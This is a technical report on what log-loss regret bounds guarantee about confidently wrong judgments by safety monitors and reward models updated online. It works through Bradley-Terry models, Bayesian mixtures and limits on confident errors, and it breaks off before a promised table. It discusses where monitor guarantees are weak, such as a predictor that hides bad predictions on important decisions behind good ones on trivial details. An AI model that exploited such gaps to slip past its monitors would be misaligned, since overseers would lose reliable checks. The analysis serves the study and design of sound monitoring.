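# What log-loss regret bounds guarantee about confidently wrong safety judgments by reward models trained online

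## What does a reward model do when it learns a safety criterion online?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another AI system, as a stand-in for human judgment. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard technique for training chat assistants. People choose between pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. Monitors such as safety classifiers, also called guardrails, do a similar job while a system is in use. They judge whether a request, a response or an AI agent's action breaks a safety rule, so that the operator can block or investigate it.

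Developers usually train such a model once and then leave it unchanged. *LiSA* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, describes existing guardrails as largely fixed during use. Sandoval and Topcu observe in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) that safety classifiers get worse as traffic changes. One remedy is to keep training the model while it is in use. Ming, Chen and colleagues describe such a system, in production at the company Sangfor, in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). The system updated a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail in six rounds on live traffic, and they report that it adapted to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human work.

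Learning theory calls the limiting case, in which the model updates after every label, online learning. The typical theorem bounds the learner's regret, which is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model in some class. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs and labels. That is attractive for a safety monitor, since nobody can predict its inputs and some of them come from people trying to fool it. But the errors that matter most for safety, in which the model was almost certain that something unsafe was safe, may be very few. The subject of this report is whether a bound on total loss constrains those few errors.

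### The protocol

Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2020), in *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance*, set out the standard form of the problem. There are T rounds. In round t the learner receives an input $x_t$, states a probability $p_t$ that the label will be 1, and then sees the label $y_t$, which is 0 or 1. It incurs the log loss

$$\ell(p_t, y_t) = -y_t \ln p_t - (1-y_t)\ln(1-p_t),$$

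which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the label that then occurred. The unit is the nat. After that the learner updates and the next input arrives. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, describe the same protocol as a game between the learner and nature. In the worst-case version nature picks each label after seeing the prediction.

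Take a monitor that watches an AI agent at work on a company's servers, with label 1 for "unsafe".

In round 1 the agent reads a log file. The monitor has no labeled examples yet and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5. A reviewer labels the action safe, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats.

In round 2 the agent restarts a test server. The monitor now gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.1, the label is again "safe", and the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats.

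In round 3 the agent deletes an old directory, and the monitor assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.01. The directory held the only backup, so the reviewer labels the action unsafe. The monitor's loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. The total loss after three rounds is 5.40 nats, 85 per cent of it from round 3.

The monitor's update rule depends on the algorithm. The simplest rule is for a monitor whose probability is a logistic function of a weighted sum of features, $p_t = \sigma(w \cdot x_t)$ with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The monitor adds $\eta\,(y_t - p_t)\,x_t$ to its weights $w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The step is proportional to the gap between label and probability. If the inputs are of similar size, the third round, with a gap of 0.99, moves the weights about ten times as far as the second, with a gap of 0.1.

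Round 3 is a confident error at level 0.01. A confident error at level ε is a round in which the model gave probability ε or less to the label that occurred. Round 3 is also a missed unsafe case, because the model judged the action safe and the reviewer labelled it unsafe. Log loss does not distinguish missed unsafe cases from false alarms, so a monitor that gives 0.99 to "unsafe" for a harmless action also loses 4.6 nats. Nor does the loss depend on the stakes. It would have been the same if the directory had held nothing of value and the reviewer had merely applied a strict rule.

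Log loss grows with the model's confidence in a wrong label. The loss is 6.9 nats if the model gave the true label a probability of 0.001, 13.8 nats if it gave one in a million, and infinite if it gave zero. Each tenfold drop in that probability adds 2.3 nats. Counting mistakes instead would assign a loss of 1 whenever the less probable label occurs, so a monitor that gave the true label 0.49 would get the same loss as one that gave it 0.000001. Bilodeau and colleagues explain that log loss needs its own mathematics because its values and gradient can be unbounded, whereas classification loss is bounded.

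The difference also shows up in averages. Suppose that one action in twenty of a certain kind is unsafe and that the monitor can't tell beforehand which one. A monitor that always assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.05 loses 0.20 nats a round on average, while one that always assigns it 0.001 loses 0.35. The two monitors make the same number of mistakes, since both always predict "safe" and are wrong one time in twenty, so only log loss penalizes the second monitor's overconfidence.

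### Regret

No learner can keep its total log loss low on every sequence. If nature always picks the label to which the learner gave the smaller probability, each round costs at least 0.69 nats, and a million rounds cost at least 693,000. Bilodeau and colleagues give this impossibility as the reason for studying regret, which measures the learner against a comparator: a fixed model from a stated class, chosen with hindsight. Write $p_w(x)$ for the probability that the fixed model with weights w gives to label 1. The regret is then

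$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_t, y_t) \;-\; \min_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_w(x_t), y_t).$$

The comparator loss is the minimum of the second sum. Suppose the best fixed model for the three rounds above gives "unsafe" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Its loss is 0.105 + 0.105 + 0.511 ≈ 0.72 nats, so the monitor's regret is 5.40 − 0.72 = 4.68 nats. The comparator has the unfair advantage of being chosen after all three labels are known, but it must use the same weights throughout, while the learner may change its weights every round.

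For a logistic model with d features, the usual comparator class contains all weight vectors of length at most B, which limits how certain the comparator can be. If B = 10 and inputs are scaled to length at most 1, the weighted sum lies between −10 and 10, so no member of the class gives a label a probability below about 0.000045 or loses more than about 10 nats in a round. With d = 100 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, a suitable learner has a regret of at most about 622 nats.

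That figure is added to the loss of the comparator, the best fixed model in the class. If the comparator loses 50,000 nats over the million rounds because the labels are noisy or the features are poor, the learner can lose up to 50,622 nats and still satisfy the bound. A monitor can therefore meet its regret bound and still perform badly, provided that every model in the class performs about as badly.

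### Comparisons, and the missing zero point

So far the monitor has judged one action at a time. Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, and the standard way to turn comparisons into probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Each item i has a score $r_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

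$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where σ is the same logistic function as before.

If a reward model gives one response a score of 2 and another a score of −1, it assigns a probability of σ(3), about 0.95, to the judge preferring the first. The log loss is 0.05 nats if the judge prefers the first response and 3.05 nats if the judge prefers the second.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes how developers usually build such a model. They take a language model, feed it the prompt and the response, and put a small linear layer on top of its final internal state, so that a single number comes out. Call that internal state φ, a list of d features, and the weights of the linear layer w. The score of response a is then $w\cdot\varphi(a)$, and

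$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(w\cdot\varphi(a) - w\cdot\varphi(b)\big) = \sigma\big(w\cdot(\varphi(a)-\varphi(b))\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression with the difference of the two feature lists as its input. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this interpretation to work by Böckenholt in 1988. Any theorem on online logistic regression therefore applies to online Bradley-Terry models, with $x_t = \varphi(a_t)-\varphi(b_t)$, as long as φ stays fixed while w is updated. If developers retrain the whole network on the incoming labels, the score is no longer linear in the learned parameters, and theorems about linear models do not cover it.

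The Bradley-Terry model also cannot represent cyclic preferences, whatever features it uses. If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores reproduce those preferences, and Fang and colleagues list such cycles among the model's limitations. When these three comparisons recur equally often, the best Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and incurs an average log loss of 0.69 nats per round. The regret bound still holds, but the loss from this misfit is counted in the comparator's loss rather than in the regret.

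The more serious limitation for safety is that comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. Adding 100 to both scores in the example above leaves the difference at 3. In the code that Lambert prints, the linear layer has an additive bias by PyTorch's default. The bias is the same for every response, so it cancels from every comparison, and the comparison loss never moves it from its random starting value. The constant can also differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Comparisons between responses to one prompt therefore cannot show whether both are fine or both are terrible. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility, and *The Hitchhiker's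 Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that safety gating needs a further calibration layer to turn scores into probabilities. A single threshold on the score is not enough if the constant varies from prompt to prompt.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) uses a second kind of label to set the missing zero point of the score. Annotators rank pairs of responses by harmfulness and also mark each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" means free of risk in all 14 categories of harm. The model gives each response a cost C, which is higher for more harmful responses. The paper then introduces a virtual response that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has cost zero. Labeling a response "unsafe" means judging it more harmful than this virtual response, which has probability σ(C − 0) = σ(C). The safety label can therefore be treated as another Bradley-Terry comparison, against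 a fixed reference.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, arrive at a similar solution by letting annotators reject every response. This "outside option" has a score of zero by definition, and a response counts as acceptable if its own score is positive. The standard for acceptability may differ from prompt to prompt, which deals with the varying constant. Their experiments on film-review sentiment suggest that the gap matters in practice. When a system without the outside option picked the best of N responses, the number of unacceptable picks more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32. A version of their method that declines to answer below a threshold cut such failures by 70 per cent. Film reviews are very different from dangerous agent actions, but a system can pick the least bad of several unacceptable responses in either setting.

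Training on comparisons and safety labels together can cause errors of its own. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a toy example for the cost model of Dai and colleagues, in which annotators label a response safe but slightly less harmless than another safe response. Five responses yield ten pairs, so the comparisons outnumber the labels two to one. Training the model to give the less harmless response a higher cost than the safer one pushes that cost to about +0.1, and any cost above zero counts as unsafe. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a low loss on a mixture of comparisons and safety labels need not mean correct verdicts.

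The same holds for regret bounds. A bound on the log loss of comparisons limits errors in judgments of the form "a is safer than b". A guarantee about the judgment "a is safe" requires measuring log loss on labels for that judgment, which can be either direct labels or comparisons with a fixed reference. Both fit the protocol, and "the label" below means one of these two kinds when discussing missed unsafe cases.

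### Why do without assumptions on the data?

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares two kinds of guarantee. Under a batch guarantee, a predictor trained on enough examples will, in expectation, do almost as well on a new example from the same distribution as the best fixed predictor in the comparison class. An online guarantee doesn't assume a distribution. For any sequence of examples, the total quality of the predictions is close to that of the best fixed predictor.

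Christiano prefers the online guarantee. He considers the batch guarantee more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic setting, because the data a system sees after training normally come from a different distribution. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that operators of these classifiers assume future inputs will resemble the calibration data, and that a fall in accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent goes unnoticed until true labels arrive. A batch guarantee can therefore stop holding without warning. The online guarantee doesn't depend on the distribution staying the same, as long as labels keep coming.

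Christiano explains why regret in prediction grows slowly despite this generality. Once the label is known, the learner can work out how every model in the class would have done, including those that nobody used, so its regret grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. When a system has to try an option to find out how good it is, the regret typically grows in proportion to the number of options. *Adaptive Minimax Regret against Smooth Logarithmic Losses over High-Dimensional ℓ1-Balls* (2018) describes a setting, with Gaussian noise and very many features, in which the best achievable regret grows at the same rate as the best achievable error under a known noise model, so dropping the assumption does not worsen the rate.

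Christiano calls these models "pretty crude" and acknowledges that an online guarantee does not characterise an algorithm's performance very well. He also describes a predictor that offsets bad predictions on the decisions that matter with good predictions on trivial details. This is possible because the guarantee bounds only the total excess loss. In the running example, 622 nats over a million rounds averages about 0.0006 nats a round. A million equal excesses of that size would reach the bound, but so would a much smaller number of rounds in which the monitor was nearly certain and wrong. This leaves the question of what a bound on the total implies about the largest individual excesses.

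## How small can the regret of an online Bradley-Terry model be?

The bound of 622 nats holds for a learner that averages the probabilities predicted by every possible weight vector, giving more influence to those that have predicted well so far. This Bayesian mixture is called Bayesian model averaging in statistics and exponential weights in learning theory.

### Averaging over models

Wu, Heidari and colleagues describe the procedure in *Regret Bounds for Log-loss via Bayesian Algorithms*. Before the first round, the learner assigns each model w in the class a credence π(w), with the credences summing to 1. In each round, it receives the input and predicts the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by their current credences. When the label arrives, it multiplies each model's credence by the probability that model gave the label, then rescales the credences to sum to 1.

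Suppose the class contains only two monitors, which judge the server agent's three actions, involving the log file, the test server and the deleted backup. The cautious monitor gives "unsafe" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, and the lax one gives 0.02 each time. With equal starting credences, the mixture gives 0.060, 0.058 and 0.285. The two "safe" labels raise the lax monitor's credence to 0.54, because it gave "safe" a higher probability, and the "unsafe" label then cuts it to 0.04. The mixture's total log loss is 1.38 nats and the cautious monitor's is 0.72, so the regret is about 0.65 nats.

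A short calculation shows that it could not have been much larger. Write $q_t$ for the probability that the mixture gave to the label of round t, and $q_t(w)$ for the probability that model w gave to it. The factor by which the learner rescales in round t is exactly $q_t$, so the product of these factors over all rounds is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t \;=\; \sum_{w} \pi(w)\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t(w) \;\ge\; \pi(w^*)\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t(w^*),$$

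where $w^*$ is the best model in hindsight. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the products into total losses. The mixture's loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by at most $\ln(1/\pi(w^*))$. With N models and equal credences this is ln N, which comes to 0.69 nats for two models and 13.8 nats for a million. The number of rounds does not appear, and neither does any assumption about the labels.

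The mixture is not always the best possible learner. Wu and colleagues construct finite classes for which some learner achieves regret of order √(ln N), while a mixture over the class has regret of at least order ln N, whatever its starting credences.

### From a million models to every weight vector

A logistic model has infinitely many possible weight vectors, each with prior probability zero, so the bound $\ln(1/\pi(w^*))$ is infinite. But weight vectors close to the best one predict almost as well, and together they have positive probability. Kakade and Ng used this fact to derive an explicit bound in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*. Under their prior, the d weights are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance ν².

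They start from a more general form of the inequality above. For any distribution Q over weight vectors, the mixture's loss is at most the average loss of the vectors in Q plus the relative entropy KL(Q‖π), which measures how much more concentrated Q is than the prior π. If Q puts all its probability on one model $w^*$ of a finite class, the relative entropy is $\ln(1/\pi(w^*))$, which gives the earlier bound.

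Now let Q be a normal distribution centred on $w^*$, with a small variance s² for each weight. For an input of length at most 1, the score $w\cdot x$ then varies around $w^*\cdot x$ with a variance of at most s². The second derivative of the log loss with respect to the score is p(1−p), which never exceeds 1/4. The spread therefore raises the expected loss by at most s²/8 a round, or Ts²/8 in total. The relative entropy is

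$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi) = d\ln\frac{\nu}{s} + \frac{\|w^*\|^2 + d s^2}{2\nu^2} - \frac d2 .$$

A smaller s reduces the first cost and increases the second. The best compromise is $s^2 = 4d\nu^2/(4d+T\nu^2)$, and substituting it gives

$$R_T \;\le\; \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{2\nu^2} + \frac d2 \ln\!\left(1+\frac{T\nu^2}{4d}\right).$$

The paper gives a slightly weaker version for logistic regression, without the 4, because it bounds the second derivative by 1. Replacing that 1 with 1/4 in the same proof yields the sharper version.

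In the running example, with d = 100, B = 10, T = 1,000,000 and a prior variance of ν² = B² = 100, the first term is at most 100/200 = 0.5. The second is 50 × ln(250,001), or 621.5. The sum is 622 nats. (With the paper's cruder constant it would be 691.)

The compromise value of s is 0.02 here, against a prior spread of 10. The bound of 621.5 nats is what the finite-class formula would give if each of the 100 weights could take 500 distinguishable values, since 100 × ln 500 is also 621.5. Ten times as many rounds add only 115 nats, and a tenfold increase in B adds 230, because both just make the grid of distinguishable values finer. Doubling the number of features to 200 raises the bound to 1,174 nats, because each new weight adds its own grid.

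Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, suggest a prior variance of B²/d, which is 1 in the running example. This raises the first term of the bound to 50 nats but lowers the second to 391, so the total falls to 441 nats.

In the long run, no learner can have far less regret than the mixture. *Logistic Regression Regret* (Shamir, 2020) proves lower bounds that apply to every learner and have the same leading term as the mixture's regret, (d/2) ln T. When inputs have length at most 1, however, the lower bound is roughly (d/2) ln(T/d³), which is zero or less for 100 features and a million rounds.

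A second method does give a lower bound on regret for the running example. Wu and colleagues use the Shtarkov sum, S, which adds up, over all possible label sequences, the highest probability that any model in the class gives to each sequence. A learner's own probabilities must sum to 1, so on at least one sequence some model's probability is at least S times the learner's, and the regret is at least ln S. In the case considered here, each input has one feature equal to 1 and the rest zero, and each feature appears 10,000 times. A weight vector of length up to 10 can set all 100 weights anywhere between −1 and 1, so the problem includes predicting 100 separate coins with unknown biases between 0.27 and 0.73. Each coin adds about 3.67 nats to ln S. No learner can therefore guarantee a regret below about 367 nats, and the mixture with the better prior is within 75 nats of that bound.

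### Why a safety monitor needs a large B

The lowest probability a model can give a label is 0.000045 with B = 10 and $1/(1+e^3)$, or 0.047, with B = 3. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is unsafe and that some linear rule identifies those actions perfectly. A model with B = 3 still gives every harmless action at least a 4.7 per cent chance of being unsafe, so it loses at least 0.0486 nats a round, or 48,600 nats over a million rounds. With B = 10, the minimum loss over the same million rounds is 45 nats.

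With a prior variance of B², enlarging the class from B = 3 to B = 10 raises the mixture's regret bound only from 502 to 622 nats. In practice B may have to be larger still, because inputs rarely point exactly along the weight vector. If only a tenth of an input's length lies along it, a score of 10 requires B = 100, and the bound becomes 852 nats.

The same freedom makes worse errors possible. A model with B = 10 can commit a confident error at level 0.01, which no model with B = 3 can do. B also cannot grow without limit, because a logistic model with very large weights turns into an on/off rule. Wu and colleagues note that the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T even for on/off rules with one cutoff on a line. Removing B from the bound therefore requires some other restriction on the data, such as a margin between the two labels.

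### Why committing to one weight vector is expensive

Most learning algorithms keep a single weight vector and adjust it. Online gradient descent, the update rule of the monitor that watched the server agent, has a worst-case regret of order B√T, or 10,000 nats in the running example. Online Newton Step also uses the curvature of past losses and achieves regret that is logarithmic in T, but multiplied by a factor of $e^B$. For B = 10 that factor is 22,026, and $d\,e^B \ln T$ comes to 30 million nats. This bound is vacuous, since predicting 0.5 in every round would lose only 693,000 nats.

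The factor comes from confident errors. Newton-type methods work well when a loss has plenty of curvature relative to the square of its slope. If the model gave probability q to the label that occurred, the curvature of the log loss is q(1−q) and the squared slope is (1−q)². Their ratio is q/(1−q), the odds that the model gave to the true label. This ratio is 1 at q = 0.5, 1/99 at q = 0.01, and 1/22,026 at the lowest probability allowed by a class with B = 10. The analysis of Online Newton Step assumes this worst ratio in every round. *Efficient Improper Learning for Online Logistic Regression* (Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi, 2020) points out that the ratio gets that low only where the model is very sure and wrong.

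McMahan and Streeter asked in *Open Problem* (2012) whether a regret bound could grow logarithmically in T and only polynomially in B. Hazan, Koren and Levy showed in *Logistic Regression* (2014) that this is impossible for proper learners, which choose one weight vector from the class before they see the input. With two or more features, every proper learner can suffer regret of order √(BT), as long as T is at most of order $e^B$. For a million rounds, B must be about 14 or more for the theorem to apply, so the running example is just outside its range.

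Their construction uses three inputs. One is common but is a very short vector, so even the largest permitted weights give its label a probability of only about 0.73, and it keeps favouring larger weights. The other two are rare, and the weights that suit the common input are confidently wrong on both. For B = 10, their formula puts the common input in about 96 per cent of rounds, and on the rest the best fixed model gives the true label a probability of only about 0.002. The loss is almost linear in this region, so a slight difference in frequency between the two rare inputs decides the direction of the best weights. The learner needs many observations to detect that difference. Until then, a learner using a single weight vector has to favour one direction, and it accumulates loss if that direction is wrong.

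Foster and colleagues avoided the lower bound by dropping the requirement that the learner predict with a single weight vector. Their improper learner may predict with a mixture, which in general matches no single weight vector. The difference matters most when the weight vectors disagree. Suppose two weight vectors have equal credence and give a new action scores of −8 and 0. Averaging the weights gives a score of −4 and a probability of 0.018 for "unsafe", while averaging the probabilities gives 0.25. If the action turns out to be unsafe, the prediction from the averaged weights has a log loss of 4.0 nats, compared with 1.4 for the mixture.

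The proof uses only the fact, also used in the finite case, that the mixture's probability for a label is the average of the models' probabilities for it, so it doesn't need curvature. Foster and colleagues start from a uniform prior over all weight vectors of length at most B and obtain a regret of at most 5d ln(BT/d + e), which grows logarithmically with B. They acknowledge that the earlier analysis by Kakade and Ng gives the same rate, so a theorem answering a version of McMahan and Streeter's question was published well before they asked it.

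### What the mixture costs to compute

The obstacle is computation, because after a few rounds the credences over weight vectors form a distribution with no simple formula, and the learner has to average over it in every round. Foster and colleagues prove that their method runs in polynomial time but say that it is not practical. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) greatly reduces the computation needed. The following table gives the rates from that paper. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors in the computation time, where they also treat d as fixed. The last column applies the bounds to the running example.

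| Method | Regret, order of | Total cost, order of | Running example, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | B√T | T | 10,000 |
| Online Newton Step | d e^B ln T | T | over 30 million |
| AIOLI | d B ln T | T B² | 10,270 |
| Mixture of Foster and colleagues, uniform prior | d ln(BT) | B¹⁸ T³⁷ | 5,760 |
| Mixture of Di Gennaro and colleagues, normal prior | d ln(BT) | B³ T⁵ | 622 |

Di Gennaro and colleagues approximate the average by sampling. Because the prior is normal, the distribution over weight vectors has a single peak and falls away at least as fast as the prior, which makes it comparatively easy to sample. In each round, a random walk guided by the slope of the distribution moves the previous round's samples to new positions. The learner averages the probabilities computed from the sampled weight vectors, then shifts the result very slightly towards 0.5. With the shift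 they choose, no label in a run of a million rounds gets a probability below one in four million, so the loss in a single round cannot exceed 15.2 nats. With high probability, the approximation adds only a constant to the regret.

Even so, T⁵B³ is 10³³ for the running example, which is computationally infeasible. Most of this comes from the number of samples, since the proof requires more than 32T³ in every round. Di Gennaro and colleagues report that a small, fixed number works well in their experiments and reduces the total computation to order T². That is feasible, but the proof does not cover it. At present, an operator who needs the algorithm to finish has to give up the 622-nat guarantee and hope that the regret is similar.

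AIOLI, the method of Jézéquel and colleagues, replaces each past loss with a quadratic approximation whose curvature depends on how sure and how right the prediction was, rather than always on the worst case. Before predicting, it also adds the new input to the data twice, once with each label, which pulls the score for that input towards zero. Since the weights depend on the new input, AIOLI is improper. Its total computation is of order Td² + T ln T, but its proven regret bound has an extra factor of B. At a million rounds this bound is no better than that of gradient descent, but at 100 million rounds it is about 15,300 nats, compared with 100,000 for gradient descent.

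The most familiar method, which fits one regularised logistic regression to all past labels and predicts with the result, has the weakest theorem. The fitted weights are the single most probable weight vector under the mixture. Kakade and Ng prove, for a prior with ν at most 0.5, that the method's total loss is at most four times the comparator loss plus a logarithmic term. If the comparator loses 50,000 nats because the labels are noisy, the bound allows the method to lose more than 200,000. The factor of 4 may be an artefact of the proof, but the theorem does not bound the regret by anything close to 622.

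### A reward model that sees each comparison once

All these results carry over to Bradley-Terry models with fixed features. Work on RLHF has mostly pursued a different goal. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, designed a reward model that processes each comparison once and then discards it. Write $z_t$ for the difference between the feature lists of the two responses and $y_t$ for the judge's choice. The update is

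$$w_{t+1} = \Pi\big(w_t - \eta\,\tilde H_t^{-1} g_t\big), \qquad g_t = \big(\sigma(w_t\cdot z_t)-y_t\big)\,z_t ,$$

where Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted weight vector, with distance measured by $\tilde H_t$, if it has left the allowed region. The vector $g_t$ is the gradient that ordinary gradient descent would use. The matrix $\tilde H_t$ adds up the curvature of the comparisons so far, including an estimate for the current one, and a constant on the diagonal. The theory calls for a large constant: with d = 100, B = 10 and feature lists of length at most 1/2 it is about 20,000, while each past comparison adds at most 0.25 in any direction. Multiplying by the inverse of the matrix makes the steps shorter in directions that past comparisons have already settled than in the others. Storage and time per comparison do not grow with T, whereas refitting a model to all past comparisons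 takes longer and longer.

The theory assumes that the features are known and fixed, that the true reward is linear in them, that features and weights have bounded length, and that judges choose at random with exactly the probabilities of a Bradley-Terry model with some true weights $w^*$. These are well-specified labels. The central lemma then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error satisfies

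$$\|w_t - w^*\|_{H_t} \le O\big(\sqrt d\,(\ln(t/\delta))^2\big)$$

in all rounds at once. Here $H_t$ is the same matrix without the estimate for the current comparison, and the norm gives more importance to errors in directions with a lot of accumulated curvature.

The choice of norm is awkward for safety because the lemma permits larger errors in directions where the model's predictions are nearly always confident. A comparison with predicted probability 50 per cent adds $0.25\, z_t z_t^\top$ to the matrix, but one with predicted probability 99.9 per cent adds only about $0.001\, z_t z_t^\top$, so these directions accumulate little curvature. The difference in permitted error becomes large only once the comparisons' contributions outweigh the constant on the matrix's diagonal.

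Li and colleagues use the lemma to derive three theorems about the quality of responses chosen with the learned reward. With a fixed set of comparisons, the shortfall against the best responses depends on how well the comparisons cover those responses. If the learner can choose which comparisons to request, the shortfall is of order d√(κ/T), up to logarithmic factors. During use, the total reward lost by showing worse responses is of order d√(κT). The paper calls this total regret, but it is unrelated to log-loss regret, and none of the three theorems bounds log loss.

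The constant κ is another form of the exponential factor, since it can be as large as about $e^{2BL}$, where L is the maximum length of a feature list. With B = 10 and L = 1/2, so that differences have length at most 1, κ can reach 22,000. Over a million rounds, d√(κT) is then about 15 million. Rewards in this setting differ by at most 10, so total regret can never exceed 10 million, and the theorem's bound adds no information unless κ is smaller than this worst case.

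The algorithm is also a proper learner because it holds one weight vector at a time, so the lower bound of Hazan and colleagues applies to it on an adversarial stream if B is large enough. In their construction, the best model is confidently wrong far more often than its own probabilities imply. Li and colleagues assume this does not happen, so the two results are compatible.

### Deep reward models

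Li and colleagues train only a new last layer on top of a pre-trained language model, so the features stay fixed. No comparable theorem covers deep reward models whose whole network continues to be trained. A general bound of Wu and colleagues, of order d ln(T/d), covers some neural networks, but d is the number of trainable weights. For a guardrail with 1.7 billion weights, like the one at Sangfor, a million labels are far too few for the bound to be informative, because a monitor that always answers 0.5 has a regret below 693,000 nats. The bound also applies to a mixture over networks, which nobody can compute at that size, and not to a network trained by gradient descent.

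The number of features is less of a barrier to low regret than the fact that they change. *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models* (Kakade, Seeger and Foster, 2005) bounds the log-loss regret of Bayesian logistic regression even for infinite-dimensional classes, provided that the prior over functions stays fixed. A realistic finite example is the 4,096 features that Li and colleagues extract from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. If the inputs have length at most 1 and B is 10, the mixture's regret bound over a million comparisons is about 17,850 nats with a prior variance of B², and about 3,770 nats with the best choice of variance.

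Freezing the features makes the theorem apply, but the bound then compares the monitor only with the best last layer on those features. If a new kind of attack produces almost the same features as harmless requests, no last layer can tell them apart, and the resulting errors count towards the comparator's loss.

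## How many confident errors are possible when the labels follow a fixed rule?

A confident error at level ε costs at least ln(1/ε) nats, because the learner gave the label that occurred a probability of ε or less. No round costs less than zero. If $M_\varepsilon$ is the number of confident errors, the learner's total loss is therefore at least $M_\varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The total loss also equals the comparator loss $L^*$ plus the regret, so

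$$M_\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{L^* + R_T}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)} .$$

A learner can beat the comparator only in rounds where the comparator has positive loss, so the learner's total gains cannot exceed the comparator's total loss, $L^*$. This limits how much Christiano's predictor can offset bad predictions on important decisions with good ones on trivial details. If $L^*$ is zero, it cannot offset them at all.

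The comparator loss is zero when some rule in the class predicts every label correctly and with certainty. Reviewers who apply a written policy without exception would produce such labels, if the class contains that policy.

A Bayesian mixture over a million candidate rules with equal starting credences can make at most three confident errors at level 0.01. Its regret is at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, and each such error adds at least 4.6 nats. The same limit follows from the credences. After each round, the learner divides the correct rule's credence by the probability that the mixture gave to the label, so each such error multiplies that credence by at least 100. The credence starts at one in a million and cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most three times.

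In the running example, the 622-nat regret bound allows 135 confident errors at level 0.01. At level 0.000001, where each error adds 13.8 nats to the loss, it allows 45. The number falls slowly because an error ten thousand times more extreme adds only three times as much loss.

An error rate of 135 in a million may be too high when unsafe actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, the million rounds contain only 100 unsafe actions, and the bound allows the model to miss all of them at level 0.01. At level 0.000001, the bound guarantees that the model avoids such an extreme error on at least 55 of the 100.

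These counts also leave out the comparator loss. When B = 10, that loss is 45 nats even if the best rule gives every action a score of 10 or −10, and including it raises the count at level 0.01 from 135 to 144.

### When a margin separates the labels

The best rule usually can't give every action such an extreme score. Suppose a linear rule gets every label right with a margin of 0.01. This means that, for inputs of length at most 1, a weight vector of length 1 always gives a score of at least 0.01 on the correct side. With B = 10, the highest score that any version of this rule in the class guarantees is 0.1, so the model may give the correct label a probability of just 0.52 and lose up to 644,000 nats over the million rounds.

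Raising B to 1,400 solves this, because the guaranteed score becomes 14 and the comparator loses less than 1 nat in total. But the regret bound with a prior variance of B² rises to 1,116 nats, which allows up to 242 confident errors at level 0.01, and the bound keeps growing with T.

Di Gennaro and colleagues prove a bound for separable data that doesn't grow with either B or T. It applies to the mixture with a normal prior of standard deviation ν, for d ≥ 2 features and inputs of length at most 1. If the data are separable with margin γ and

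$$\nu > \frac{2(2+\sqrt2)\,\ln(2T)}{\gamma\sqrt{d-1}},$$

then the learner's total loss is at most

$$(d-1)\ln\frac{2}{\gamma} + c\,\ln d$$

for some constant c. This covers the entire loss, not just the regret. With d = 100 and a margin of 0.01, the leading term is 99 × ln 200, or about 525 nats. The proof also gives the remaining terms explicitly, and here they add about 5. The total of 529 nats allows 114 confident errors at level 0.01.

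The mixture's probability for the whole sequence of labels is again the prior average of the individual weight vectors' probabilities, so a lower bound on that average gives an upper bound on the loss. Let u be a direction that separates the data with margin $\gamma = 0.01$. Every direction within about 0.57 degrees of u also classifies every example correctly. The proof uses a slightly narrower cap of directions, about 0.41 degrees in radius, so that some margin remains. A long enough weight vector in this cap gives each label a probability of at least 1 − 1/(2T), and therefore gives all T labels together a probability of at least 1/e. The condition on ν ensures that the prior makes a weight vector long enough with probability at least one half. The probability that a random direction in d dimensions falls inside the cap shrinks roughly like $(\gamma/2)^{d-1}$, and the negative logarithm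 of that probability is the leading term in the loss bound.

For the running example, the condition requires ν to exceed about 996, so the learner with ν = 10 doesn't meet it. T appears only in the condition, and only logarithmically. A prior with ν = 10,000 would cover any sequence of up to about 10⁶³ rounds, and the bound on the loss would stay the same. However, a larger ν may require more computation, since the proven bound on the computation needed for sampling grows with the cube of ν.

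Dividing the budgets by the cost of an error gives the following limits, rounded down.

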